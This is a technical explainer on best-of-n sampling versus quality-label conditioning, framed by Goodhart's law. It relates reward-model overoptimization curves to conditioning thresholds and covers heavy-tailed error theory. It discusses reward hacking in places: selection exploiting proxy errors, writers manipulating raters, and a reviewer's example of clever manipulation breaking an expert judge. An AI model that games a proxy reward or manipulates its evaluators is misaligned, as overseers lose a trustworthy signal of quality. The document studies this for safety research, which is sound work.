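# Best-of-n sampling as evidence on Goodhart's law in quality-label conditioning

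## What best-of-n sampling and quality-label conditioning are

Best-of-n sampling and quality-label conditioning are two ways to get better output from a generative model than it usually produces. In best-of-n sampling, developers draw n outputs for the same prompt, score them and keep the highest-scoring one. In quality-label conditioning, they train a model on outputs paired with ratings and then prompt it with a high rating. Both rely on an imperfect measure of quality, so both are exposed to Goodhart's law, the adage from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

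A company could use conditioning to answer customers' questions. Suppose it has a large stock of answers written by people of mixed ability, and raters have given each answer one to five stars. The company puts each rating in front of its answer and trains a language model to predict the resulting text, so the model learns what answers at each rating look like. When a new question comes in, software adds "five stars" after it, and the model continues the text. Charlie Steiner's *Take 13: RLHF bad, conditioning good* (2022) describes this recipe and traces it to Decision Transformers, sequence models that learn from recorded behaviour together with the reward it earned.

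The result can beat the average person who wrote the data. Sam Marks (2022), in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, uses the Atari game Breakout as his example: a model trained on human games will, with no score in the prompt, imitate typical play, and with a high score in the prompt it will imitate the people who get high scores. In the star case the arithmetic is Bayes' rule:

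P(answer | five stars) = P(answer) × P(five stars | answer) / P(five stars)

So each answer becomes more common in proportion to how much likelier than average it is to earn five stars.

Notice that the rule mentions stars and never mentions quality. If a model imitates its demonstrators perfectly, its answers are as good as theirs on average, including in every respect that the raters overlooked. If it imitates five-star answers perfectly, its answers are exactly as good as five-star answers really are, which is a weaker promise. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains an invented citation so convincing that raters always give it five stars, and suppose that 5% of all answers get five stars. Then invented citations turn up in one five-star answer in 50. With a stricter label that only one answer in 1,000 earns, they could make up the whole of the top class. (The model has made no mistake in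 any of this! It has learned the data correctly.)

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the general form of the worry. He splits performance into a part the score captures and a hidden part it misses, and assumes that the demonstrations lose at most k on the hidden part, on average. Imitating all the demonstrations then also loses at most k. Imitating only the top fraction q by score can lose up to k/q, because no action becomes more than 1/q times as common as it was. With q at 1%, the possible hidden loss is a hundred times larger. These are worst cases, and the gain in score may well outweigh them. The k/q limit also assumes that the hidden part never adds to performance, though a finite ceiling on what it adds gives a similar limit. Without a ceiling, enormous gains on some actions could cancel enormous losses on others in the average,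 and selection might keep only the losses.

### Selecting by score

The base policy is the distribution that outputs come from before any selection. It can be a model or a population of human writers. The proxy reward is the score or label used to select outputs. In the example it is the star rating; in most experiments it comes from a reward model, which developers train to predict human preferences. Hilton and Gao (2022), in OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's Law*, explain that a proxy is useful because people have to check a response carefully to find out whether it is helpful or factually accurate, and getting a reward model's prediction takes much less effort.

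Gold reward is whatever an experiment treats as true quality, such as a human judgement, a checked answer or the score from a second reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and trained smaller ones, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies for it. Gold reward can still be wrong about actual quality. Gao and colleagues point out that human labellers sometimes choose an option that only appears to match what they want, and that their set-up cannot detect this failure.

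In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) define best-of-n as a policy that, for a prompt x, draws y₁, …, yₙ independently from the base policy and returns the one with the largest proxy reward r(x, y). With n = 1, this is the base policy. Raising n raises the expected proxy reward and moves the output distribution further from the base policy's.

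Threshold conditioning means sampling from the base policy given that the proxy reward lies in its top fraction q. Rejection sampling does this exactly, by drawing outputs until one meets the threshold. Hilton and Gao use "rejection sampling" as another name for best-of-n, as is common, but the procedures differ. Best-of-n draws a fixed number of outputs and returns the highest-scoring one without checking it against a threshold, so best-of-16 returns a poor answer when all sixteen candidates are poor.

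Exact-label conditioning means sampling from the base policy given one particular score. Prompting with "five stars" asks for an exact label, but it also amounts to a threshold because no rating is higher. On a scale from 0 to 100, asking for a score of exactly 97 differs from asking for 97 or more. A model trained on labelled data only approximates either kind of conditioning. Training examples tend to be scarcest at the top of the scale, so the approximation has the least data behind it there.

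The idea connecting best-of-n to conditioning predates current language models. Jessica Taylor proposed the "quantilizer", an agent that picks at random from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution instead of taking the single best action. Her employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, announced the work in *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015). In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn observed that a natural way to build a quantilizer is to sample from a suitably conditioned generative model, and that a naive approximation is to draw about 1/q samples and return the best. Marks replied under the post that the problem becomes trivial with reward labels in the training data, since one can condition on a reward in the top 5% of those seen so far.

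Comparing methods takes some measure of how hard each one selects. The usual measure is the KL divergence (for Kullback–Leibler) between the selected distribution π and the base policy π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average, over outputs y drawn from π, of log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

The KL divergence from the base policy is the average, over outputs from the selected distribution, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each output has become. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and zero means that selection changed nothing. In threshold conditioning, every output that passes becomes 1/q times likelier, so the divergence is log(1/q), or about 3.0 nats for the top 5%. For best-of-n, the literature has long used log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.2 nats for n = 64. Many papers treated this expression as exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound. In their counterexample, a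 model has two equally likely outputs, so the divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close when the n draws are unlikely to contain the same output twice, which is a reasonable assumption for long free-form answers at moderate n but a bad one for yes-or-no questions.

### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a pattern found in statistics tends to break down once someone leans on it "for control purposes". The version that most people quote is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, split the law into four mechanisms. Their basic model is a regulator who cannot see the goal and so admits only those states whose metric reaches some threshold c, which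 is threshold conditioning under another name. Scott Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy* illustrates all four with basketball:

- Regressional: selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for the proxy's error. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer is probably worse than the best player, who in Garrabrant's example stands 6′3″.
- Extremal: extreme values of the proxy occur in cases unlike the ordinary ones where the proxy tracked the goal. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk.
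- Causal: forcing the proxy up does nothing for the goal if the proxy was never its cause. Someone who wants to be taller notices that tall people are good at basketball, and starts practising.
- Adversarial: once people know which proxy counts, those with other aims make it look good. Aspiring professionals lie about their height.

Regressional and extremal effects require only selection, so they can affect both best-of-n and conditioning. Garrabrant calls regressional effects by far the most benign, because the option with the highest proxy value is still the best bet, even though it will turn out worse than that value suggests. Extremal effects can eliminate the gain entirely, and his abstract example is best-of-n itself. The proxy and the goal are correlated and have a joint normal distribution, except that every point outside a large circle around the average is removed. Best-of-n draws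 many points and keeps the one with the highest proxy value. At first, more draws improve both quantities. With enough draws, though, the selected point lies at the edge of the circle in the proxy's direction, where the goal is back at its average. Gao and colleagues give an example with text. Longer answers are better throughout the reward model's training data, so the reward model learns that longer is always better, and selection then reaches lengths at which this is no longer true.

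It is less clear whether causal Goodhart effects matter here. Garrabrant holds that they vanish when one samples cases with a high proxy value instead of intervening to raise it, which would exempt both best-of-n and exact conditioning. But Gao and colleagues give a causal example for reward models. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and selection yields longer answers that are no better. They expect this effect to look much like the regressional kind in their data. Manheim and Garrabrant's own scheme would place it with the regressional and extremal kinds because selection involves no intervention, so the disagreement seems to be mostly about classification.

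Adversarial effects require an agent with other goals. Gao and colleagues thought the GPT-3 models in their 2022 experiments were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, so they warned against extrapolating their results to stronger systems. In the star-rating case, adversarial effects could come from the writers. If the company paid them by the star, they had a strong incentive to manipulate the raters, and their tricks were in the data before any model was trained on it.

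One critic, in *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objected that the taxonomy's regressional kind does not feel like anything the original law was about. The objection has some merit, since a proxy that yields less than expected hasn't collapsed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, classify cases by outcome instead. Under a weak Goodhart's law, optimizing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, and under a strong one it is harmful. People who ask for ever higher labels should fear the harmful case. The reward-model literature usually calls it overoptimization, the range of selection strength in which proxy reward still rises while gold reward falls, and Gao and colleagues traced it as a curve.

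### Three ways to condition on high reward

Marks distinguished three readings of the instruction "condition on high reward". He was considering a model whose outputs go back into its training data, so that the range of recorded rewards drifts upwards over time.

One can pick a fixed score that would be satisfactory, say 100, and always ask for that. Marks likened the result to a satisficer, an agent that settles for good enough. Or one can ask for a percentile of the rewards seen so far, such as the 95th, and move the target as the record improves. He called this a quantilizer, and it was the version that he was most excited about. Or one can weight every output by the exponential of its reward, so that an output's new probability is proportional to

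π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

where β sets how gentle the weighting is. This is tilting, and it is also the ideal solution of reinforcement learning with a penalty on KL divergence from the base policy. A conditional model can carry it out in two steps: first draw a target reward, with each reward's frequency in the data multiplied by its exponential weight, then prompt the model with that target.

Marks was more nervous about exponential tilting because of how it treats outliers. Suppose the base policy produces an output once in a million draws, and its reward is 20 points above that of everything else. With β = 1, tilting multiplies the output's weight by e²⁰, about 485 million, so it makes up 99.8% of everything the system produces. Sampling from the top 5% makes it at most 20 times as common, or 20 in a million. Asking for a fixed ordinary score excludes it. This ranking can change, because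 a large β makes tilting mild, and a fixed score that almost nothing in the data reaches is an extreme request. Steiner similarly argues that asking for a high rating that people still regularly get leaves less room for exploiting raters than asking for the highest rating available, and he expects exploitation to grow as the requested rating becomes more extreme.

A commenter under Marks's post doubted that a trained model would reflect these differences. The commenter argued that after a single episode with a wildly high reward, the model would learn that such rewards exist, its estimate of the 95th percentile would jump, and its behaviour would change at once. Marks answered that the target comes from stored records, not from the model's estimate. If 10,000 episodes are stored, 500 of them are in the top 5%, and a model that always repeated the outlier would mispredict the other 499. This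 answer holds for exact conditioning, but whether it holds for a learned conditional model depends on how well training works, which only experiments can check.

Experiments on quality-label conditioning are demanding because they require training a model on labelled data, sampling outputs at many label settings, and taking a gold measurement of each batch. A best-of-n curve needs no new training, and a single batch of outputs serves for every n. Hilton and Gao describe a method that draws N outputs for a prompt, measures the proxy and gold reward of each, and ranks them by proxy reward from worst to best. The output at rank i has the highest proxy reward in C(i − 1, n − 1) of the C(N, n) possible subsets of size n, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Averaging the gold rewards with those shares as weights gives the expected gold reward of best-of-n for any n up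 to N.

Gao and colleagues used this method for their best-of-n curves and left conditioning for later. In a footnote, they suggested measuring the gold score that a Decision Transformer achieves at each proxy score it is conditioned on. Can the best-of-n curve, which is easier to produce than the conditioning curve, predict what will happen when developers condition a model on ever higher labels?

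## How a best-of-n curve translates into a prediction for conditioning

If conditioning works exactly, a best-of-n experiment contains most of the information needed to predict its results. Both methods start from the same distribution of outputs and rank them by the same proxy reward, differing only in how much weight they give each part of the ranking.

For a given prompt, the proxy percentile u of an output is the share of base-policy outputs that score no higher. *BOND* (2024), which describes a method for training a language model to imitate best-of-n output, defines the percentile this way and estimates it by sampling a batch of outputs from the base policy and counting how many score no higher. Assuming that scores are continuous, so that no two outputs tie, the percentiles of base-policy outputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 whatever the distribution of raw scores, because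 u is a rank.

Let the quality-by-percentile curve g(u) be the mean gold reward of base-policy outputs at percentile u. With a perfect proxy, the curve would rise all the way to u = 1. With an imperfect one, it may flatten or turn down near the top, which is the effect Goodhart's law describes.

### Three averages of one curve

Exact-label conditioning on the score at percentile u gives a mean gold reward of g(u), by definition. Threshold conditioning on the top fraction q gives the plain average of g over that fraction:

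T(q) = (1/q) × ∫ g(u) du, from u = 1 − q to u = 1

For best-of-n, start with the percentile of the winner. The best of n draws lies at or below u only if all n draws do, and the probability of that is uⁿ. Differentiating gives the winner's density, n·u^(n−1). Mean gold reward is therefore

B(n) = ∫ g(u) × n·u^(n−1) du, from u = 0 to u = 1

*Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) gives this derivation for the proxy reward. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove the result for gold reward in *Whether or Where?* and treat it as standard.

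The formulas for all three averages depend only on the order of the proxy scores, not their size, so best-of-n is more like percentile conditioning than tilting. Tilting can make a one-in-a-million outlier account for nearly all of the output, while best-of-64 makes it at most 64 times as common.

Translating a best-of-n curve matters when a reader has only the published curve. Anyone who has drawn N outputs for a prompt and measured both rewards can predict the result of threshold conditioning directly, by averaging the gold rewards of the top qN outputs ranked by proxy reward. Gui and colleagues compute almost exactly this. Their "tail excess" is the mean gold reward above some percentile minus the overall mean, which is the predicted gain from threshold conditioning.

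### Best-of-n is a threshold that moves

If someone draws n outputs and reveals only the runner-up's percentile, v, we can infer only that the winner's percentile is above v.

The proof takes two lines. *Order Statistics*, a set of university lecture slides, gives the joint density of any two ranked draws. For the runner-up at v and the winner at u, with percentiles in place of scores, it reduces to

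n(n − 1) × v^(n−2), for v < u

and u does not appear on the right. Once v is known, then, the winner is equally likely to be anywhere between v and 1. It is a base-policy sample conditioned on beating the runner-up.

So best-of-n is threshold conditioning with a cut, the runner-up's score, that changes from run to run. The runner-up's percentile averages (n − 1)/(n + 1), which puts the top 2/(n + 1) above the cut on average. For best-of-64 that is the top 3.1%, but in about nine runs out of ten the cut lies between the top 0.6% and the top 7.2%.

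The identity has a useful consequence. B(n) is an average of T(q) over these random cuts, and raising n shifts the cuts towards stricter ones. If a stricter threshold never lowered gold reward, more draws could never lower it either. A true best-of-n curve that falls therefore guarantees that threshold conditioning, with the same proxy and base policy, also gets worse somewhere as the threshold tightens. (The reverse doesn't hold. Averaging over many cuts can smooth away a small dip in the threshold curve, so a best-of-n curve that keeps rising is weaker evidence.)

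The cut varies less if one draws N outputs and returns a random one from the top N/M, rounded up, as Sriraman and Block (2026) propose in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They prove that the result differs from exact conditioning on the top 1/M by at most 1/N in total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Drawing 640 outputs and picking at random among the best 20 gives an average cut of 3.3% with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points, compared with 2.1 points for best-of-64. With M fixed, extra draws make the cut more precise without strengthening selection, whereas in best-of-n they strengthen it.

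### Matching selection strengths

A translation table needs some rule for deciding when a value of n and a top fraction q are equally strong. KL divergence is the usual rule, and for a threshold it is log(1/q). Best-of-n makes an output at percentile u n·u^(n−1) times likelier, so its divergence is the winner's average of

log n + (n − 1) × log u

The average of log u for the winner is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. When n is large, this is almost 1 nat less than log n, because best-of-n often returns outputs from below the top 1/n of the distribution. Hilton and Gao remark in OpenAI's post that one might have guessed log n by assuming that best-of-n roughly takes the top 1/n.

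Another rule is to match best-of-n and conditioning by proxy win rate, the chance that a selected output outscores a fresh draw from the base policy. With continuous scores, this equals the selected output's mean percentile. Beirami and colleagues show that best-of-n's proxy win rate is at most n/(n + 1), with equality when there are no ties. For a threshold that keeps the top fraction q = 1/M, Sriraman and Block give a win rate of 1 − 1/(2M). Setting the two rates equal gives q = 2/(n + 1), which is also the average cut from the runner-up identity.

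A cautious reader might prefer to match the largest factor by which selection can raise any output's probability, since this is the relevant rule for worst cases. The factor is n for best-of-n and 1/q for a threshold, so the match is q = 1/n. For example, Carey's limit of k/q on the hidden loss becomes k × n under best-of-n.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Top fraction by equal KL | Top fraction by mean cut | Top fraction by largest multiplier |
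|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 53% | 40% | 25% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 16% | 11.8% | 6.3% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 4.2% | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.27% | 0.20% | 0.10% |

For large n the three rules give about 2.7/n, 2/n and 1/n. They disagree because a threshold multiplies the probability of every surviving output by the same amount, whereas best-of-n's multiplier varies between outputs. Mroueh's *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows the pattern using Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL divergence and gives more weight to the largest multipliers as the order rises. A threshold's divergence is log(1/q) at every order, while best-of-n's changes with the order. Setting the two equal gives the KL match at order 1, nearly the mean-cut match at order 2, and the largest-multiplier match in the limit of high order.

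Although best-of-64 and conditioning on the top 4.2% both have a KL divergence of 3.17 nats, best-of-64 returns something from below the cut in about one run in 15, when none of its candidates reaches the top 4.2%. But it also selects from the extreme top more often. According to Gui and colleagues, half of best-of-64's selections are above the 99th percentile. The exact figure is 47%, compared with 24% for the threshold. For the top 0.1%, the figures are 6.2% and 2.4%. If the proxy fails only among its very highest scores, the failure will affect best-of-n about twice as much as a threshold with the same KL divergence, or more.

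Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare how hard different methods optimize, because a policy can drift in ways that add divergence without changing the proxy or gold reward. In their experiments, reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n, and the two methods looked more alike when compared by proxy reward. This favors the mean-cut column, though the choice matters less here because the three columns never differ by more than 1 nat.

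### An invented case

A made-up curve shows how good the translation is. For each output, let

E = −ln(share of base-policy outputs that score higher)

so that E is 2.3 at the 90th percentile, 4.6 at the 99th and 6.9 at the 99.9th. Suppose that gold reward is g = E − 0.1E². None of these numbers come from an experiment. The curve rises through most of the ranking, peaks at E = 5 and then falls.

Under the base policy E has an exponential distribution, with E averaging 1 and E² averaging 2, so mean gold reward before selection is 0.8. Now apply a threshold and write L = ln(1/q). Among the outputs that pass, E behaves like L plus a fresh draw from the original distribution. Substituting this into g and averaging gives

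T = 0.8 + 0.8L − 0.1L²

Gold reward peaks at 2.4 when L = 4, a threshold that admits the top 1.8% of outputs. At L = 8, which admits only the top 1 in 3,000, gold reward is back to 0.8. Outputs selected at that threshold score very well on the proxy but are no better than unselected ones.

For best-of-n, the largest of n values of E has mean H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n and variance S = 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n², so

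B(n) = H − 0.1 × (H² + S)

This peaks at 2.34 around n = 82, and the gain over the base policy is gone by about n = 4,200. The next table compares best-of-n with the thresholds that two of the matching rules assign to it.

| n | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, equal-KL threshold | Gold reward, mean-cut threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.51 | 1.27 | 1.45 |
| 16 | 2.08 | 1.93 | 2.05 |
| 64 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.37 |
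| 1,000 | 1.72 | 2.04 | 1.91 |

Mean cut is the better match at three of the four values of n. Equal KL errs in both directions because best-of-n takes more of its outputs from the highest percentiles than conditioning does, which helps while g is still rising and hurts once the outputs with the highest proxy scores lie past the peak. Neither rule is a good match at n = 1,000. Someone who read 1.72 off the best-of-n curve and expected the same from conditioning on the top 0.2% would underestimate the result by about 0.2, or about a fifth of the gain that remains.

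In this example, an exact label can safely be pushed further than a threshold. The best exact request is for the score at the top 0.67%, which yields 2.5. Asking for that score *or better* yields 2.3, because it also lets in all the outputs past the peak. Similarly, for any curve that rises to one peak and then falls, the best threshold is below the peak. At that threshold, the outputs exactly at the cut are as good as the average of everything above it, so the curve must still be rising there. On a fine-grained scale, a request for exactly 97 may therefore be safer than a request for 97 or more. If 97 is already past the peak, the exact request is still better, because outputs at 97 are better than those above it, but a somewhat lower exact request would be better than both.

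### Reading a curve backwards

Computing a best-of-n curve from g is easy arithmetic, but recovering g from a curve is harder, and a published curve usually covers a limited range of n.

Gui and colleagues prove that a best-of-n curve can't have more turning points than g. So if best-of-n gets worse as n grows, g must turn down somewhere. They also give a formula for the value of one more draw. An extra draw changes the result only if it beats the current winner, and gold reward then changes by the difference in g between their percentiles. The step from n to n + 1 therefore depends mostly on the slope of g over a wide range of percentiles around the top 1/n. In the invented case, best-of-n starts to fall around n = 82, although g peaks at about the top 1 in 150.

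In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) also convert proxy scores to percentiles, but they make a stronger claim. According to their theorem, gold reward under best-of-n either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once, for any bounded true reward. This is too strong as worded, because gold reward can turn twice. For example, if it is 1 between the 30th and 90th percentiles and again in the top 0.1%, and 0 everywhere else, a single draw averages 0.60 and the better of two averages 0.72. The average drops to 0.05 by n = 45, then climbs back to 0.63 by n = 1,000. The single-turn result does hold when g has a single peak, as Gui and colleagues show, and perhaps most real proxies are like that. But it isn't safe to assume this of an unfamiliar reward model, and a curve that has started to fall may rise again.

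A best-of-n curve also has limited resolution at the top percentiles. Two quality-by-percentile curves could be identical up to the 99.9th percentile and as different as possible above it. Gui and colleagues' bound implies that the best-of-64 results for the two curves would differ by at most 6.2% of the full range of gold reward, which measurement noise could easily hide. But conditioning on the top 0.1% would give completely different results in the two cases. A best-of-64 curve is therefore decent evidence about labels given to a few percent of the data, but close to no evidence about a label given to one output in 1,000. Gui and colleagues advise never to extrapolate a rising curve beyond the number of outputs in the pool, and the advice applies equally to extrapolating from n to a label.

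### Coarse labels set a ceiling

Star ratings are discrete. Suppose that 20% of the answers in the data have five stars. Exact conditioning on five stars makes each of these answers five times as common and removes the rest, for a KL divergence of log 5, or 1.6 nats. By the KL rule, this is about best-of-12. Developers can't get stronger selection from these labels, because exact conditioning doesn't distinguish between five-star answers.

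The rarer the top label, the higher the ceiling. If 5% of the data has the top label, the ceiling is 3.0 nats, which best-of-n reaches at about n = 53. If only 0.1% has it, the ceiling is 6.9 nats, which best-of-n reaches at about n = 2,700.

If a best-of-n curve measured with a fine-grained reward model peaks at n = 82, a model conditioned on a 20% label should stop well before the peak, as long as the stars and the reward model rank answers the same way. With the invented curve, it would get 1.83, compared with 2.4 at the best threshold. Its designers would see no overoptimization and might wrongly conclude that conditioning is immune to it.

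Best-of-n reaches the same ceiling when it selects by star rating and breaks ties at random. With 20% of answers at five stars, the chance that none of n answers has five stars is 0.8ⁿ, which is 7% for n = 12 and less than one in a million for n = 64. Once one answer has five stars, more draws can only replace it with another random five-star answer. Ties also complicate thresholds. When 20% of answers tie for the top label, "the top 5%" is undefined without a rule for choosing among them. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which defines quantilizers and best-of-k side by side, has to treat outcomes exactly on the quantilizer's threshold separately.

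### One cut-off for every prompt

The analysis so far concerned a single prompt. It extends to many prompts under best-of-n because best-of-n draws the same number of outputs for each one. Gui and colleagues rank outputs within each prompt, average the resulting curves, and show that the best-of-n formula also holds for the averaged curve.

A label such as "five stars" usually means the same thing on every prompt, so conditioning on it selects more strongly on some prompts than on others. Suppose half of all questions are easy and 39% of their answers earn five stars, while the other half are hard and only 1% do. Overall, 20% of answers have the top label. Conditioning is mild on the easy questions (0.94 nats, about best-of-6) and severe on the hard ones (4.6 nats, about best-of-270). The average over prompts is 2.8 nats, well above the 1.6 nats calculated from the overall share. Whenever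 the share varies between prompts, the average divergence exceeds the logarithm of one over the average share.

So a global cut-off selects hardest where top labels are rare, and these may be the worst places to select hard. Suppose raters mistakenly give five stars to one bad answer in 200, on every kind of question. These mistakes would make up 1.3% of the five-star answers to easy questions and half of the five-star answers to hard ones. A best-of-n curve averaged over all questions would not show this difference.

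One remedy is to label each output with its percentile among outputs for the same prompt, estimated as in *BOND*. This requires several scored outputs per prompt, which a developer can generate from a model but may not have in a dataset of human answers. Another remedy is to estimate how common the top label is on each prompt and translate the best-of-n curve separately for each one.

### What the translation assumes

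The arithmetic in this section is exact, but it applies to a trained model only under five assumptions.

- The same labeller scores both. If a reward model picks the best-of-n winners and human raters supply the labels, the two have different blind spots, and there are two g curves instead of one. Even the number of raters matters, since the average of ten ratings is a different proxy from a single rating.
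- The base policy is the same. Best-of-n usually samples from a language model, while a labelled dataset may come from thousands of people. The top 1% of one can be much better than the top 1% of the other, or contain more answers written to please the raters.
- Selection happens within each prompt, at the same strength on every prompt. A global label breaks this, as above.
- The model has learned the conditional distribution faithfully. Best-of-n returns an output that the base policy actually produced, whereas a learned conditional model has to generate one from what it inferred about the label. With 100,000 labelled answers, a label earned by the top 0.1% comes with 100 examples. The model might blur these together with lower-rated answers, which would weaken the selection, or it might exaggerate whatever features distinguish them. Arithmetic can't settle which, so it takes experiments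 that condition a model directly.
- The requested label occurs in the data. Raising n from 1,000 to 10,000 always has a definite meaning, because the winner is still a draw from the base policy. A request for six stars on a five-star scale has none. Bayes' rule would divide by a probability of zero, and the model's answer depends entirely on how it extrapolates.

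## Theory of when stronger selection lowers true quality

Stronger selection lowers true quality when the quality-by-percentile curve turns down near the top, and the shape of that curve depends on the proxy's errors. In the simplest model, an output's proxy score S is its true quality V plus an independent error X that averages zero:

S = V + X

If V and X both have normal distributions, outputs that score exactly s have a mean quality of

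m + (s − m) × var(V) / [var(V) + var(X)]

where m is the mean quality before selection. Gao and colleagues give this formula in an appendix to their 2022 paper, as the mathematical form of regressional Goodhart.

Suppose that true quality averages 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, and that rating errors also have a standard deviation of 10. On average, half of each extra rating point is then true quality and the rest is luck, so an answer rated 70 is worth 60 on average, and an answer rated 90 is worth 70. This fraction stays the same however high the rating goes, so asking for a higher label always helps.

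Stronger selection helps less and less, though, because high ratings quickly become rare. The top 10% of answers by rating have a mean quality of 62.4, the top 1% 68.8, the top 0.1% 73.8 and the top 0.01% 78.0. Best-of-64 gives 66.6 and best-of-1,000 gives 72.9. The ratings of the top 0.01% average 106, so a developer who took them at face value would overestimate quality by 28 points, but would still have gained from selecting. This model therefore can't produce the declines in gold reward that experimenters have observed, so the errors in those experiments either aren't normal or aren't independent of quality.

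### Heavy and light tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Incomes and stock-market returns are the usual examples. Normal distributions have light tails.

To see why this matters, suppose that half of all answers are good, with a quality of 1, and half are bad, with a quality of 0. A rating is the quality plus an independent error. To reach a bar of t, a good answer needs an error of at least t − 1, and a bad answer needs an error of at least t. Among the answers that pass, the ratio of good to bad is therefore

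P(X ≥ t − 1) / P(X ≥ t)

The table compares normal errors (standard deviation 1) with symmetric power-law errors, for which P(X ≥ x) = ½ × (1 + x)⁻³ when x is positive.

| Bar t | Normal errors: answers passing | Normal errors: good share | Power-law errors: answers passing | Power-law errors: good share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 76% | 28% | 89% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 87% | 4.1% | 77% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 94% | 1.3% | 70% |
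| 5 | 0.0016% | 99% | 0.32% | 63% |

With normal errors, the chance of an error of at least x falls by a larger factor with each extra unit of x, so a good answer's head start of one unit matters more as the bar rises. With power-law errors, the head start gradually stops mattering, because an error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99. At a bar of 100 the good share is 50.7%, barely better than picking at random. Exponential errors are the borderline case. If P(X ≥ x) = ½e⁻ˣ for x ≥ 0, a good answer is e times as likely as a bad one to clear any bar from 1 upwards, so the good share stays at 73%.

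Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both outcomes, and two of their theorems are about threshold conditioning. Theorem 5, which covers heavy-tailed error, assumes that V and X are independent, that V has a finite mean, and that X is subexponential, which means that when the sum of two independent draws of X is very large, one draw almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it. It also assumes that V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X: for some p > 1, tᵖ × P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t rises. Under these assumptions, the mean of V given V + X ≥ t returns to the unconditional mean of V as t rises. They call this catastrophic Goodhart because, in the limit, selection does no better than not selecting at all.

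Theorem 6 gives conditions under which stronger selection raises true quality. If P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t increases, as it does for normal errors, and V is independent of X with a finite mean and no upper limit, then the mean of V given V + X > t grows without limit.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), an earlier post on the same mathematics, covers the case where quality and error are both heavy-tailed. An extreme score then comes almost entirely from quality or almost entirely from error, and rarely from a mixture. If one of the two has a heavier tail by a wide enough margin, strong selection increases only that one.

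These theorems describe limits that developers never reach. With power-law errors, the top 4.1% of answers in the table are still far better than average, and even the top 0.32% are well above it. If error is independent of true quality V, selection can never push the mean of V below its level without selection. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023) gives a short proof. For any fixed error x, an answer passes the threshold t only if V is at least t − x, and requiring a minimum V cannot lower its mean. This still holds after averaging over x. Best-of-n is an average over thresholds, so the same floor applies to it. Heavy tails can therefore explain a gold curve that falls back to its starting level, but not one that falls below it.

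The curve never dips if the logarithm of the error's density is concave, as it is for normal, uniform and exponential errors. Mean quality then never falls as the score rises, whatever the distribution of quality. This standard statistical result is more useful here than Theorem 6 because it applies at every threshold instead of only in the limit.

### Measured tails

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails, a small OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha. In their most realistic test, Starling scored 16,000 short texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal, with a longer tail on the low side. The small model's scores on random strings of tokens also looked normal. Starling's scores on 30,000 random strings were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail, but a language model rarely writes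 random strings.

Sampling gives little evidence about events too rare to appear in the sample, so Kwa and colleagues also used an optimizer to search for token sequences with high reward. A policy that gave the best sequence found in 1% of its answers would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and would raise mean reward by less than 0.03. Conditioning would raise it far more at the same divergence. The search covered a tiny part of the space, and they don't claim to have excluded a heavy tail. Still, 16,000 samples cover the range of n and q that developers commonly use, and in that range Starling's tail looks light.

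Light tails are less clearly reassuring to anyone who conditions on the score. Best-of-n and percentile conditioning use only the order of the scores, so replacing every positive score with its logarithm leaves the selected outputs unchanged but can turn a heavy tail into a light one. The tail of a reward model's scores is informative about selection only on a scale where score equals quality plus independent error. A histogram of scores can't show whether the model uses such a scale.

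### Errors that depend on quality

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence seems to fail in practice. Open reward models look light-tailed, and independent light-tailed error should prevent overoptimization, but Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the error isn't independent, because outputs with large errors also tend to have features that make them bad. They don't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors, or that a better search would find heavy tails in the open models.

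A reviewer's comment under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* takes the objection further with examples that are in effect extremal cases. Smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but not in a world with more imitation faces than real ones. An expert can judge an ordinary research proposal well, but "superhumanly clever manipulation" in a proposal could completely break the connection between the expert's judgment and the proposal's quality. The reviewer did not expect such effects to behave like independent noise at all.

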